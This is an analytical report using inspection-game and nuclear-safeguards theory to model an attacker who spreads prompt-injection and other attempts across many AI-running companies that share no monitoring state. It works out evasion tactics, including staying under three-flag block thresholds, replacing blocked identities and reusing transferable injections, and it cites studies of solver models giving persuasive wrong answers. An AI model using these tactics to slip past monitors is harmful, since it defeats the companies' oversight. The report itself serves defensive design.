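# Game-theoretic models of attackers who spread attempts across weakly coordinated AI defenders

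## Inspection games and defenders that share no state

Companies that run AI agents or sell access to AI models each watch their own traffic for attacks. An attacker can spread a campaign over many of these companies so that each sees only a small part of it. Game theorists have studied similar problems since the early 1960s, mostly for arms control, using inspection games. These games model an inspector with limited or imperfect checks and another party who may gain by breaking a rule. No paper seems to solve the whole game of one attacker against many loosely coordinated AI defenders. The parts of a solution are spread across separate literatures on inspection, statistical verification and security games with several defenders.

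Suppose a hundred companies each run an AI agent that reads incoming email and acts on it. One attacker emails all of them, and no company sees another's logs. Company 1 flags the message and blocks the sender, but the other ninety-nine don't know this, so each judges the attacker's email from scratch.

Each try against one company is an attempt, which may succeed, fail or draw a flag. A defender is any unit that judges traffic and responds on its own. Here each defender is a company, but it could also be a single AI agent or the monitor attached to one account. A defender's defensive state is the information it keeps and uses in later decisions, such as past flags, suspicion scores and blocked identities. The hundred companies may hold a lot of defensive state between them, but they share none of it.

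### What coordination can mean, and what the attacker can want

Coordination among defenders can mean pooled monitoring, shared blocking or coordinated scheduling. With pooled monitoring, the companies combine their evidence before anyone decides whether to raise an alarm, so signals that are too weak individually can justify an alarm together. With shared blocking, each company still judges alone, but once one blocks an attacker, all of them do. With coordinated scheduling, the companies jointly choose where to direct their limited inspections, so that they do not all check the same thing on the same day. A group can have any one of these without the others. For instance, companies can share a blocklist while keeping their raw logs to themselves, but the list stays empty if no company ever sees enough to raise an alarm.

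The attacker's aim matters as much. One attacker needs a single success anywhere, such as one stolen credential that opens a supplier's network. Another wants as many successes as possible, as in fraud, where every victim pays. A third wants a fixed total and gathers it in pieces that are of little use until the set is complete. The classic example comes from nuclear safeguards, where a thief takes small amounts of material until there is enough for a bomb.

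### The two-by-two game

The simplest inspection game has one defender, one attacker and a single encounter. The defender inspects or does not. The attacker makes an attempt or refrains. Take the following payoffs, invented for illustration, with the defender's listed first:

| | Attacker refrains | Attacker attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Defender inspects | −1, 0 | −1, −20 |
| Defender does not inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 5 |

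The defender loses 1 for each inspection, which always catches an attempt if there is one. If nobody inspects an attempt, the defender loses 10 and the attacker gains 5. A caught attacker loses 20, through exposed tools, closed accounts or legal trouble.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. No cell of this table is a Nash equilibrium, because in each cell one side would gain by switching. If the attacker refrains, the defender saves 1 by not inspecting. If the defender does not inspect, the attacker gains 5 by attacking. If the attacker attacks, the defender prefers to inspect, and if the defender inspects, the attacker prefers to refrain.

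The equilibrium must therefore be mixed, meaning that each side randomizes with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. Let q be the probability of an attempt. The defender loses 1 by inspecting and an average of 10q by not inspecting, so it is indifferent when q = 0.1. Let p be the probability of inspection. The attacker gains an average of 5(1 − p) − 20p from an attempt and zero from refraining, so it is indifferent when p = 0.2. In equilibrium, the defender inspects one time in five and the attacker attacks one time in ten.

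Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs, so a heavier penalty for the attacker reduces inspections but not attacks. Raising the attacker's loss from 20 to 45 lowers the inspection rate from 0.2 to 0.1 and leaves the attack rate unchanged. Lowering the inspection cost from 1 to 0.5 halves the attack rate.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If the fare is f, the fine b and the cost of checking one passenger e, inspectors should check a share f/b of passengers, and a share e/b will travel without paying. At that rate of evasion, the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus attributes part of the shortfall to the checks not being purely random and to regular fare dodgers, who often recognised the inspectors before they could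 start work. Attackers can similarly evade a defender whose checks follow a pattern.

### Commitment

The circle breaks if the defender can commit to a policy, announcing it before the attacker acts and then keeping to it. The defender commits to the same inspection rate as in the mixed equilibrium, the attacker refrains altogether, and the defender ends up better off. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves this in general for two-by-two games with circular preferences like those above. In the example, the attacker gets zero either way, but the defender's average cost drops from 1 to 0.2 because inspections are now the only expense.

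We can assume that an exactly indifferent attacker behaves, because the defender can always inspect very slightly more and make an attempt a losing choice. At p = 0.21, an attempt loses the attacker 0.25 on average, and inspection lowers the defender's payoff by 0.21 on average.

The promise to inspect is harder to keep than to make, because when deterrence works, inspections find nothing, and a manager looking at a year of empty reports has good reason to cut the inspections. Von Stengel imagines an inspector who commits by letting a roulette wheel with verifiable odds decide each day whether to inspect. The attacker cannot use commitment in the same way, since someone under a legal duty can hardly announce a plan to break it.

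The figure of 20 for the attacker's loss may also be too high in the case of the hundred companies. An attacker whom Company 1 catches may lose only an account there and go on to Company 2 with everything else intact. If that loss is 1 instead of 20, the inspection rate needed for deterrence rises from 20% to 83%. Shared blocking increases the attacker's loss from being caught at any company, so each company can deter with far fewer inspections of its own.

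### False alarms and misses

We have assumed so far that every inspection gives the right answer, but real monitors make two kinds of error. The false-alarm probability, α, is the chance of raising an alarm when there is no attack. The miss probability, β, is the chance of raising no alarm when there is an attack, so the detection probability is 1 − β.

Avenhaus models both errors for a state under an arms-control treaty. If misses are the only errors and checks cost nothing, the state complies when the detection probability exceeds d/(b + d), where d is its gain from an undetected violation and b is now its loss from a detected one. With the attacker's 5 and 20 from the table, the threshold is again 0.2. A monitor that reads everything and catches slightly more than one attempt in five therefore deters as well as a perfect inspector who checks slightly more than one in five.

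False alarms make the two sides' incentives circular again. Suppose each side loses 1 from a false alarm, the defender loses 2 from a caught attempt and 10 from a missed one, and the monitor misses half of all attempts. Avenhaus's formula then gives an equilibrium attack rate of 1 in 41 when the false-alarm probability α is 0.1, and 1 in 21 when α is 0.2. Doubling α nearly doubles the attack rate because a defender with a noisy monitor will run it only if attacks are common enough to justify the false alarms.

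Commitment helps the inspector here too. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector always checks, chooses α and credibly announces it. A higher α catches more violations but also raises more false alarms, so the inspector's best choice is the lowest α at which the state no longer gains by cheating. The state then complies, and the only remaining losses come from false alarms.

This model fits AI services imperfectly because the treaty has only one inspected party, who decides whether to cheat. Most accounts on an AI service belong to people who would never attack anything, and they face false alarms whatever the attacker does. A low α therefore has a benefit that the treaty model leaves out.

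### From one encounter to a campaign

A model of a single encounter leaves out attackers who can try again, but the original inspection game already covered a series of encounters. In the RAND paper *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Dresher solved the game for a cheat who wants to commit one violation and for a cheat who wants to commit as many as possible. Von Stengel extended it to any number of violations with a different reward for each, so it also covers stealing bomb material a little at a time.

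These models are about periods of time, but the periods can stand for companies that an attacker visits one after another. Suppose there are 100 companies and the inspector can inspect 20 of them. Von Stengel's game ends when the inspector first catches a violation, just as shared blocking would end the attacker's attempts. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, study versions that continue after a catch, as would happen without shared blocking. In their example, someone dumps truckloads of toxic waste in a river, at most one a day, and pays each time the inspector is there to see it. Neither paper covers AI or groups of companies, so the figures in the table come from applying their formulas to this case. The figures hold if every inspection catches the attempt, the attacker suffers no penalty for being caught beyond any loss of later attempts, and the inspector picks the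 20 companies at random, which is optimal here.

| Attacker's aim | A catch ends the campaign | A catch changes nothing elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One success anywhere | 80% chance | certain |
| As many successes as possible | 3.8 on average | 80 |
| Five pieces, worthless unless complete | 32% chance | certain |

The 3.8 is the average number of unwatched companies that the attacker passes before reaching a watched one, which is (n − m)/(m + 1) for n companies and m inspections. The 32% is the chance that 20 random inspections all miss five given companies.

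Shared blocking helps most against an attacker who wants as many successes as possible, cutting the average number from 80 to about 4. It helps much less against an attacker who needs only one success, who still gets it four times in five. Coordinated scheduling makes little difference in this example. With shared blocking in place, the average number of successes rises only from 3.8 to 4.0 if each company instead decides independently to inspect with probability 0.2. But the companies here are identical, so a joint schedule can improve very little. Pooled monitoring makes no difference because each inspection is conclusive by itself.

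Von Stengel also proves that the inspector's best strategy is the same for every number of intended violations and does not require knowing whether earlier violations went undetected. A defender can therefore use it without knowing the attacker's aim. The result holds only if the penalty for a caught violation is proportional to what that violation would have earned. If an attacker would lose the same account for a small theft as for a large one, the condition fails and the best inspection rate depends on the attacker's aim.

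### From test bans to AI oversight

Dresher's memorandum was part of a wave of work on verification in the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspections. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the field's history into periods. From about 1961 to 1968, researchers concentrated on a nuclear test ban and paid little attention to measurement errors. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, inspectors had to judge from imperfect measurements whether nuclear material was missing, so the theory expanded to include statistical testing and material accountancy, the comparison of recorded with measured amounts. The period after 1985 brought treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, as well as apparent failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea.

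*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the inspector's task as an ordinary hypothesis-testing problem, except that the other side can manipulate the data. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) uses the same distinction to separate inspection games from quality control, which looks for accidental faults. An attacker who spreads attempts over a hundred companies manipulates the data that each of them sees.

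Several groups applied these games to AI in 2026. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat one language model as a solver, which may give a persuasive wrong answer, and another as an auditor, which decides whether to check. Their game has the circular structure described above, and in its mixed equilibrium the solver's rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs. A harsher penalty for the solver therefore makes the auditor check less often but doesn't change how often the solver misbehaves. They also point out that learning systems generally do not settle into this equilibrium, which is a reason for caution about using it as a forecast.

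Their remedy is to keep changing the rewards during training. In a coding experiment with a small model, this reduced the share of all responses that were wrong attempts from 0.619 to 0.286, while with fixed rewards it stayed near 0.6. Each method had only one training run. On a separate benchmark, the adaptively trained model also made fewer wrong attempts, partly because it declined many more tasks. It solved fewer problems overall than a model trained with simple fixed rewards. The solver is also a model in training, not an outside attacker. A short passage on several auditors is closer to the case of the hundred companies. Agarwal and colleagues expect free-riding, duplicated escalation and cascades in which auditors set off one another's false alarms, but do not analyse any of these.

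*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a small worked example about audits of AI data handling. An auditor inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control with probability 0.8. The chance of finding a given fault is then 0.32 in one audit and 0.686 over three yearly audits. If an attacker made one attempt at each of three companies, and each company caught it with probability 0.32, the chance of at least one catch would also be 0.686. But the audited firm has to answer for a fault found in any year, whereas a catch by one of several companies that share no state protects only that company.

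In the two-by-two game, announcing the inspection rate helped the inspector and had no downside. Commitment is less simple when the inspector also sets payments. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies someone who pays for AI work and may inspect it, and finds that an optimal contract need not exist. One way to guarantee that one exists is for the payer to commit to the payments but not to an inspection policy.

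*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest proposal, which is to apply Stackelberg security games to AI safety. In such a game, a defender commits to a randomised allocation of limited resources over a set of targets, and an attacker observes the allocation and picks a target. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the Coast Guard and Los Angeles airport have used these games to plan patrols. Kim and colleagues suggest using them to audit human feedback for poisoned data, to divide reviewers among areas such as medicine and coding before a model's release, and to decide which model should handle which task. They concede that no attacker will see the whole auditing policy, but they defend the assumption that attackers can observe it as cautious, because a policy that works despite partial leaks should also work when less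 leaks out.

The paper is a research agenda with no experiments, and its hardest problem is probably estimating the payoffs. An airport can put a rough value on each terminal, but nobody has comparable figures for the harm from a poisoned batch of training data, and Kim and colleagues list this among their open challenges. Their framework also assumes that a single defender controls all the resources and that the attacker strikes one target, whereas the case of the hundred companies has many defenders and an attacker who strikes more than one target.

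## How an attacker divides attempts among defenders who judge alone

An attacker with ten attempts can make them all at one company or one at each of ten. The better choice depends on how quickly a company's chance of catching the attacker rises with the number of attempts it sees.

### The rule for spreading

Suppose the attacker must complete M attempts, and a catch at any company ends the campaign. Let m_i be the number of attempts at company i, and let d(m) be the probability that a company catches someone who makes m attempts there. If the companies judge independently, the chance of finishing uncaught is the product of 1 − d(m_i) over all companies. The attacker's best division maximizes this product, which is the same as minimizing the sum of g(m_i), where g(m) = −log(1 − d(m)).

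If each further attempt at a company adds more to g than the last one did, g is convex and the attacker should spread the attempts evenly. If each adds less, g is concave and the attacker should make them all at one company. If each adds the same amount, g is a straight line and the division makes no difference. This is a standard property of convex functions, not a published result about AI defenders. The table shows the attacker's chance of finishing ten attempts uncaught under three invented monitoring rules.

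| How each company judges | All ten at one company | One at each of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects each attempt with probability 0.1 | 35% | 35% |
| Flags half of all attempts and blocks at the third flag | 5% | 100% |
| Inspects one account in ten and sees everything it has done | 90% | 35% |

Under the first rule, g is a straight line, because every attempt carries the same risk wherever it happens. Under the second, g is convex, because the first two attempts at a company are safe and the risk builds only from the third. A monitor that adds up weak evidence until it passes a threshold also has a convex g, at least when the noise in the evidence follows a fixed bell curve. Under the third rule, g is concave, because the first attempt exposes the account to the whole risk of inspection and later attempts add nothing.

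Random inspections of whole companies work like the third rule. If inspectors check 20 of 100 companies, an attacker has a 32% chance of collecting five pieces held by five different companies, and an 80% chance if one company holds all five.

A company may also combine rules. Suppose each company catches one new account in ten at sign-up and afterwards blocks an account at its third flag. The attacker's best plan for ten attempts is then to make two at each of five companies, which avoids being caught 59% of the time. Using more companies would add sign-up checks, while using fewer would risk a third flag.

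In the straight-line case, the attacker is indifferent between concentrating and spreading attempts only as long as the inspectors stay where they are. *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (McCann and Dahan, 2022) solves a game in which a defender places sensors of different accuracy in separate parts of a network, and an attacker wants as many undetected attacks as possible. Each attack in a watched part has the same chance of being detected, however many other attacks are made there. The attacker still spreads attacks out, because the defender would respond to concentrated attacks by moving the best sensors to that part of the network.

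Their worked example has five parts containing 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 components. The attacker can hit ten components, and the defender has four sensors with accuracies of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. In equilibrium, the defender rotates the three best sensors among the three largest parts, which gives each of those parts a detection probability of 0.6. The weakest sensor goes to the fourth part, and the smallest part has none. The attacker hits every component in the two small parts and divides the other seven attacks evenly, on average, among the three large ones. An average of 5.4 of the ten attacks go undetected. One defender owns all four sensors, though, whereas a hundred separate companies have no way to rotate their monitors among themselves.

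McCann and Dahan's *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources* extends the model to smuggled items of different values and to players who are unsure of each other's resources. The inspector gains nothing by hiding how good the detectors are, because the equilibrium strategies don't depend on detector quality. Secrecy matters more under a three-flag rule, where an attacker who knows the threshold can stop at two attempts per company.

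### When each company blocks only for itself

Suppose the companies share no information. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01 and, independently, draws a flag with probability 0.5. A company blocks the attacker at its third flag. The attacker keeps trying at each company until blocked, then moves to the next. These numbers are invented, and the results below are calculated from them.

Flags arrive every two attempts on average, so the third comes after an average of six. The chance that every attempt up to and including the next flag fails is (0.5 × 0.99)/(1 − 0.5 × 0.99), or about 0.980. For three flags it is 0.980³, or about 0.942, so the attacker has a 5.8% chance of at least one success at a single company. The chance of failing at all 100 companies is 0.942¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0025, so the attacker has a 99.75% chance of succeeding at least once. This is consistent with the average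 of six successes expected from 600 attempts at 1% each.

With shared blocking, the campaign ends at Company 1's third flag, and the chance that any attempt succeeds drops to 5.8%. If a flag also stopped the attempt that triggered it, the chance would be 95% without shared blocking and 3% with it.

An attacker who knows about the shared blocklist does better by spreading attempts across companies than by staying at Company 1 until the third flag, because the three-flag rule is convex. Two attempts at each company can never produce a third flag, and 200 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, give an 87% chance of at least one success.

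| | Stays until blocked | Stops after two attempts per company |
|---|---|---|
| Each company blocks for itself | 99.75% | 87% |
| Shared blocks, separate flag counts | 5.8% | 87% |
| Shared blocks, one joint flag count | 5.8% | 5.8% |

An attacker who can tell when an attempt draws a flag does better still by leaving each company after the second flag. This gives the attacker four attempts per company on average and a 98% chance of success, again without triggering a block. Shared blocking alone is therefore a weak defence against a careful attacker. The companies also have to count flags together, which is a simple form of pooled monitoring.

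Joint counting makes honest users more likely to be blocked. Suppose an honest sender writes to every company three times, and each message has a 1% chance of being flagged by mistake. With separate counts, the chance that at least one company blocks this sender is about one in ten thousand. With a joint count and the same threshold of three flags, it is 58%. To avoid this, the companies would have to raise the threshold or weigh the evidence more carefully.

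### New identities

A block applies to an account, an address or a payment card, and the attacker may be able to get another. With a joint flag count, each new identity gives the attacker about six more attempts and another 5.8% chance of success. Twelve identities give a slightly better than even chance, fifty give 95%, and a hundred give 99.75%, the same chance the attacker had when the companies shared nothing.

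An attacker needs 17 identities on average to get a first success. If a new identity costs $1, the attack is profitable when a success is worth more than about $17, ignoring other costs. If an identity costs $100, a success has to be worth more than about $1,700. Shared blocking therefore deters fewer attacks when identities are cheap to replace.

In Lohn's (2026) model in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, doubling the number of times a caught attacker can come back has the same effect as doubling the number of attackers.

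AI may also reduce the labour of returning after a ban. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, a report on tests of its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, describes a simulated influence campaign on social media. The simulation includes account bans and rate limits to test whether a model can keep the campaign running. A version of the model with reduced safety training had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios, while the fully trained models refused the task. The scores cover the whole campaign, so they don't isolate how well the model recovered from bans.

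### Are attempts really independent?

The 99.75% figure is calculated as if every attempt were independent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for jailbreak attempts. A 1% chance of success per attempt gives about a 60% chance of at least one success in 90 independent attempts, but the paper warns that this may not apply to adaptive attacks or requests that differ in difficulty.

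Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that AI will make the independent case more common. Worms and botnets already make huge numbers of attempts, but they repeat the same technique, so a defence that stops one copy typically stops them all. An AI attacker could make each attempt different. If a target has k layers of defence and each fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one breach in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p^k)^N.

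Lohn's conclusion is fairly hopeful, because every extra layer multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs. With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that any of five attackers gets through is about one in a thousand. By the same formula, 25 such layers would keep the chance about that low against a million attackers. Suppose each of the hundred companies in the earlier example adds two independent layers that each stop 90% of otherwise successful attempts. An attacker who works through all the companies then has a 5.8% chance of success, the same as with one joint flag count, without the companies having to share anything.

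Lohn has also been more pessimistic. In an op-ed summarised in CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), he warned that layered defence could break down against adaptive attackers at large scale. The two positions are compatible if real layers are too few or tend to fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes evidence of shared failures from a study by Nogueira and colleagues, in which twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. Defensive layers built on similar models may also fail together.

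Lohn also models attackers who learn. Once they break a layer, it stays broken until the defender detects them and repairs every layer. With 15 layers that take about 20 attempts each to break, and a 5% chance of detection per attempt, there is less than a 5% chance that any of a hundred thousand such attackers achieves a breach.

This depends heavily on the repairs. Suppose the hundred companies have identical layers and tell each other nothing. Each time the attacker is caught, it loses access to one company but keeps what it learned there. Lohn's figures imply that the attacker would fail about 285 times before breaking all 15 layers, and so would be caught about 14 times. An attacker with less than a one-in-a-million chance against one company would almost certainly get into one of the hundred. Lohn does not consider this case, but it is the natural one for companies that buy the same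 product and do not share information about their incidents.

Some of Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, allow a rough check on whether attempts succeed independently. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.3% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 18 scenarios, but it did so in only 7. In a separate test of computer use, all five successes against Claude Opus 5 in 2,800 attempts came in one of 14 scenarios.

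Successes therefore cluster in a few easy scenarios, and repeated attempts on a hard one succeed less often than the simple formula implies. But hard scenarios may become easier as the attacker improves. A stronger version of the coding attacker, trained longer on more varied attacks, succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against the same Sonnet model.

### Companies that run the same model

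Now suppose that all hundred companies run the same AI model with the same settings, and an attacker sends each the same message. In the extreme case, the message works on all of them or on none. If it has a 1% chance of working, the attacker has a 1% chance of any success, compared with 63% if the companies fail independently. The average number of successes is one in both cases. But for an attacker who needs a piece from each of five companies, shared failure raises the chance of success from one in ten billion to one in a hundred.

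Partial correlation falls in between. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives formulas for attempts on many different requests and for repeated attempts on one request, when difficulty varies according to a beta distribution. The formulas apply equally well to defenders. For example, a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9 gives an average success rate of 1%, with most targets nearly impossible and a few fairly easy. The probability that at least one of 600 attempts succeeds is then 99.8% if each is made on a newly drawn target, but 34% if all are made on the same target.

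An attacker can get around this by varying the message instead of the company. Extra companies then help mainly by allowing a few more attempts each before they block. Suppose that different messages succeed independently 1% of the time and each company separately blocks the attacker at the third flag. The attacker uses up about 17 companies on average before finding a message that works. If that message works half the time at the remaining 83, trying it once at each yields about 41 more successes. Without reusing successful messages, the attacker would average six successes over the whole campaign.

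One half may be a reasonable guess for the chance that a successful attack works again on the same model. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% by model, so the 1% assumed above is realistic for the stronger models. These rates are upper bounds for single attempts, because participants saw the full conversation before writing each attack. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Anthropic makes a stronger claim in its system card, that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it.

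Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks across all the models, which is the most direct measurement here of how often attacks transfer between companies that use different models. Attacks that had beaten the most robust model worked on the others roughly half to four-fifths of the time, while attacks that had beaten one of the weakest models almost never worked on the most robust. A warning about an attack that got past the best-defended company is therefore likely to be more useful to the others than one from the worst-defended. However, the sample included only 44 attacks on the most robust model, and participants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

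Shared failures also occur outside security. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of forecasting agents that ran the same model, which made ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the usual formula for correlated averages, a hundred would be equivalent to only about 1.5. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, although some of the answers may have leaked into the training data. Forecasting errors are only a rough guide to security failures. A single correlation also cannot describe attacks that transfer well from strong models to weak ones but badly in the other direction.

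Whether an attack transfers from one model to another also depends on the type of attack. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks tuned to one language model's internal representations mostly had no effect on other models, while attacks written as ordinary text are known to transfer. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) proposes that transfer is more likely between models that represent the same inputs in similar ways, and uses a measure of that similarity to predict transfer.

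Companies could in principle choose models that fail on different cases. Many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree on individual cases, but *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that standard training often fails to produce this variety unless developers aim for it. Buying from different providers doesn't ensure it either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points to evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and recommends comparing how the models behave.

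## One pooled test against many separate tests

The three-flag examples treated evidence as flags that a company can count, but much real evidence is weaker. A company may see slightly more suspicious traffic than usual and have no way to tell an attack from an ordinary fluctuation. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at plants that handle uranium or plutonium as powders and solutions, where measurements never match the records exactly.

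### Missing material and measurement error

In material accountancy, if a plant starts a period with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should then hold 110 kg, which is called its book inventory. If staff measure only 108 kg at the end of the period, the missing 2 kg is called material unaccounted for, and it may be a measurement error or a theft. According to the US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Material Unaccounted For*, a plant that handles countable items should have no difference between its book and measured inventories, while a plant that handles bulk material should expect one.

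The usual solution is an alarm threshold. According to *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, the accounting system raises an alarm when the difference exceeds two to three standard deviations of its measurement error. If the standard deviation is 1.5 kg, the missing 2 kg would not raise an alarm.

If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a test with false-alarm probability α detects a theft of size μ with probability Φ(μ/σ − U(1 − α)). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and U is the inverse of Φ, so U(0.95) is about 1.645. A theft of 1.645 standard deviations therefore has a 50% chance of detection when α is 0.05.

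A patient thief can take a little in each of several periods, so that no single difference looks large. The inspector has n differences to judge, and they are correlated because each period's closing inventory is the next period's opening inventory. Overestimating that inventory makes the first period's loss look smaller and the second period's loss look larger.

### The best test and the best split

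*Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) treats this as a game between a plant operator and an inspector. The operator wants a fixed amount of material, set to 1. A smaller amount is useless and any excess adds nothing, as for the attacker who needs a complete set of pieces. The operator decides in advance how much to take in each period. The inspector chooses a test with a false-alarm probability of at most α, looks at all n differences, and decides at the end whether to raise an alarm. The game is zero-sum because the inspector wants to maximize the probability of detection and the operator wants to minimize it.

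When α is fixed, this game does not depend on the two sides' gains and losses. Avenhaus (1982), in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, considers this a major advantage because hardly anyone can estimate those values. They matter only in a second game, which determines α and whether the operator cheats.

The solution is Avenhaus and Zamir's Theorem 2.6. It assumes that the n differences are jointly normal with a known covariance matrix Σ, which lists the variance of each difference and the covariance of each pair. With **1** standing for a column of n ones, **1**′Σ**1** is the sum of all the entries in Σ, which is also the variance of the sum of the differences. The theorem has three parts:

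- The inspector's best test raises an alarm when the sum of the differences exceeds U(1 − α) × √(**1**′Σ**1**).
- The operator's best plan is to divide the total in the proportions Σ**1**/(**1**′Σ**1**).
- The detection probability is then Φ(1/√(**1**′Σ**1**) − U(1 − α)).

The best test uses only the sum of the differences. Every intermediate inventory cancels out of that sum, leaving the first inventory plus all net deliveries minus the last inventory. Inspectors who care only about eventual detection can therefore ignore the intermediate inventories.

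The operator plans to steal more in periods with more noise. Each period's share of the theft is proportional to the covariance between its difference and the sum. If the differences are independent, this covariance is the period's own variance, so a period with twice the standard deviation gets four times the theft. The single-period formula gives the detection probability, with the whole theft as μ and the standard deviation of the sum as σ.

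Avenhaus proves the result and credits it to work with John Jaech and to a separate 1981 study. If the inspector knew the operator's split, m, the best test would be a weighted sum of the differences with weights Σ⁻¹m, and it would detect the theft with probability Φ(√(m′Σ⁻¹m) − U(1 − α)). The operator wants to minimize m′Σ⁻¹m while still taking 1 in total, and the split Σ**1**/(**1**′Σ**1**) does this. Against that split, all the inspector's weights are equal, so the best weighted sum is the plain sum. The plain sum also rises by 1 however the operator divides the theft, so the operator cannot gain by changing the split.

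### From periods to companies

The theorem is about successive periods at one plant. Applying it to the hundred companies is this report's own extension, but it has some precedent in the nuclear literature, where Avenhaus and Jaech's *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* considers division by place as well as by time.

In the translation, each period becomes a company, and each difference becomes a score that the company computes from its traffic, minus the score's normal average. The amount stolen becomes the trace, the amount by which the attack shifts the score. If M is the total trace over all n companies, pooled monitoring detects the attack with probability Φ(M/√(**1**′Σ**1**) − U(1 − α)).

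Suppose n = 100 companies have independent scores, each with a variance of 1. The attacker leaves a total trace of M = 30, spread evenly, so each company's score rises by 0.3 standard deviations. The chance of any false alarm in the group must be 0.05.

With pooled monitoring, the calculation is short:

1. The sum of the scores has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.
2. The alarm threshold is 1.645 × 10 = 16.45.
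3. The attack raises the sum by 30 on average, so the detection probability is Φ(30/10 − 1.645) = Φ(1.355), or about 91%.

With separate tests, each company raises an alarm on its own evidence alone, and all hundred must share the same 5% allowance for false alarms:

1. If a is each company's false-alarm probability, then (1 − a)¹⁰⁰ = 0.95, which gives a = 0.000513.
2. Each company's threshold is U(1 − 0.000513), or about 3.283.
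3. Each company detects the attack with probability Φ(0.3 − 3.283) = Φ(−2.983), or about 0.00143.
4. The chance that at least one company detects it is 1 − (1 − 0.00143)¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

The companies therefore catch the attacker 91% of the time when they combine their evidence and 13% when they don't, even though the evidence is the same. Spreading attempts evenly is also the attacker's best choice against the separate tests, by the threshold rule in the previous section.

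Each company could instead accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. At least one would then almost certainly raise an alarm during an attack, but the chance of at least one alarm with no attack would also be 99.4%. The attack would raise the average number of alarms only from 5 to about 9.

Pooling in smaller groups recovers part of the gain. In the table, each group adds up its members' scores, and the groups share the 5% allowance equally.

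| Number of groups | Companies in each | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 13% |
| 10 | 10 | 42% |
| 2 | 50 | 81% |
| 1 | 100 | 91% |

Avenhaus and Frick (1974), in *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems*, proved the corresponding result for a nuclear plant. One balance for the whole year always gives a higher detection probability than separate tests on several shorter balances. They also proved that each further subdivision lowers the detection probability if inventories are measured perfectly and the remaining error is spread evenly over the periods. That special case is mathematically the same as the case of independent, equally noisy companies. Under other assumptions, they showed that the detection probability eventually falls to α as the balances get shorter, so an alarm is no more likely with a theft than without one.

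Companies can get most of the benefit without sharing their full scores. Suppose each reports only whether its score is above or below its normal average. About 50 of the 100 companies report "above" when there is no attack, and about 62 do during the attack. If the group raises an alarm when 59 or more report "above", its false-alarm probability is 4.4% and it detects the attack about 75% of the time, far more often than a hundred separate tests would.

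### Why the attacker still spreads

The pooled test has a 91% chance of detecting this attack however the attacker divides it. The theorem still prescribes an even split, because only against that split is the plain sum the best test, which means the group gains nothing from learning the attacker's plan. Suppose instead that the attacker used only 50 of the companies, with a trace of 0.6 at each, and the group found out which 50. It could drop the other scores, which contribute only noise, and detect the attack 99.5% of the time.

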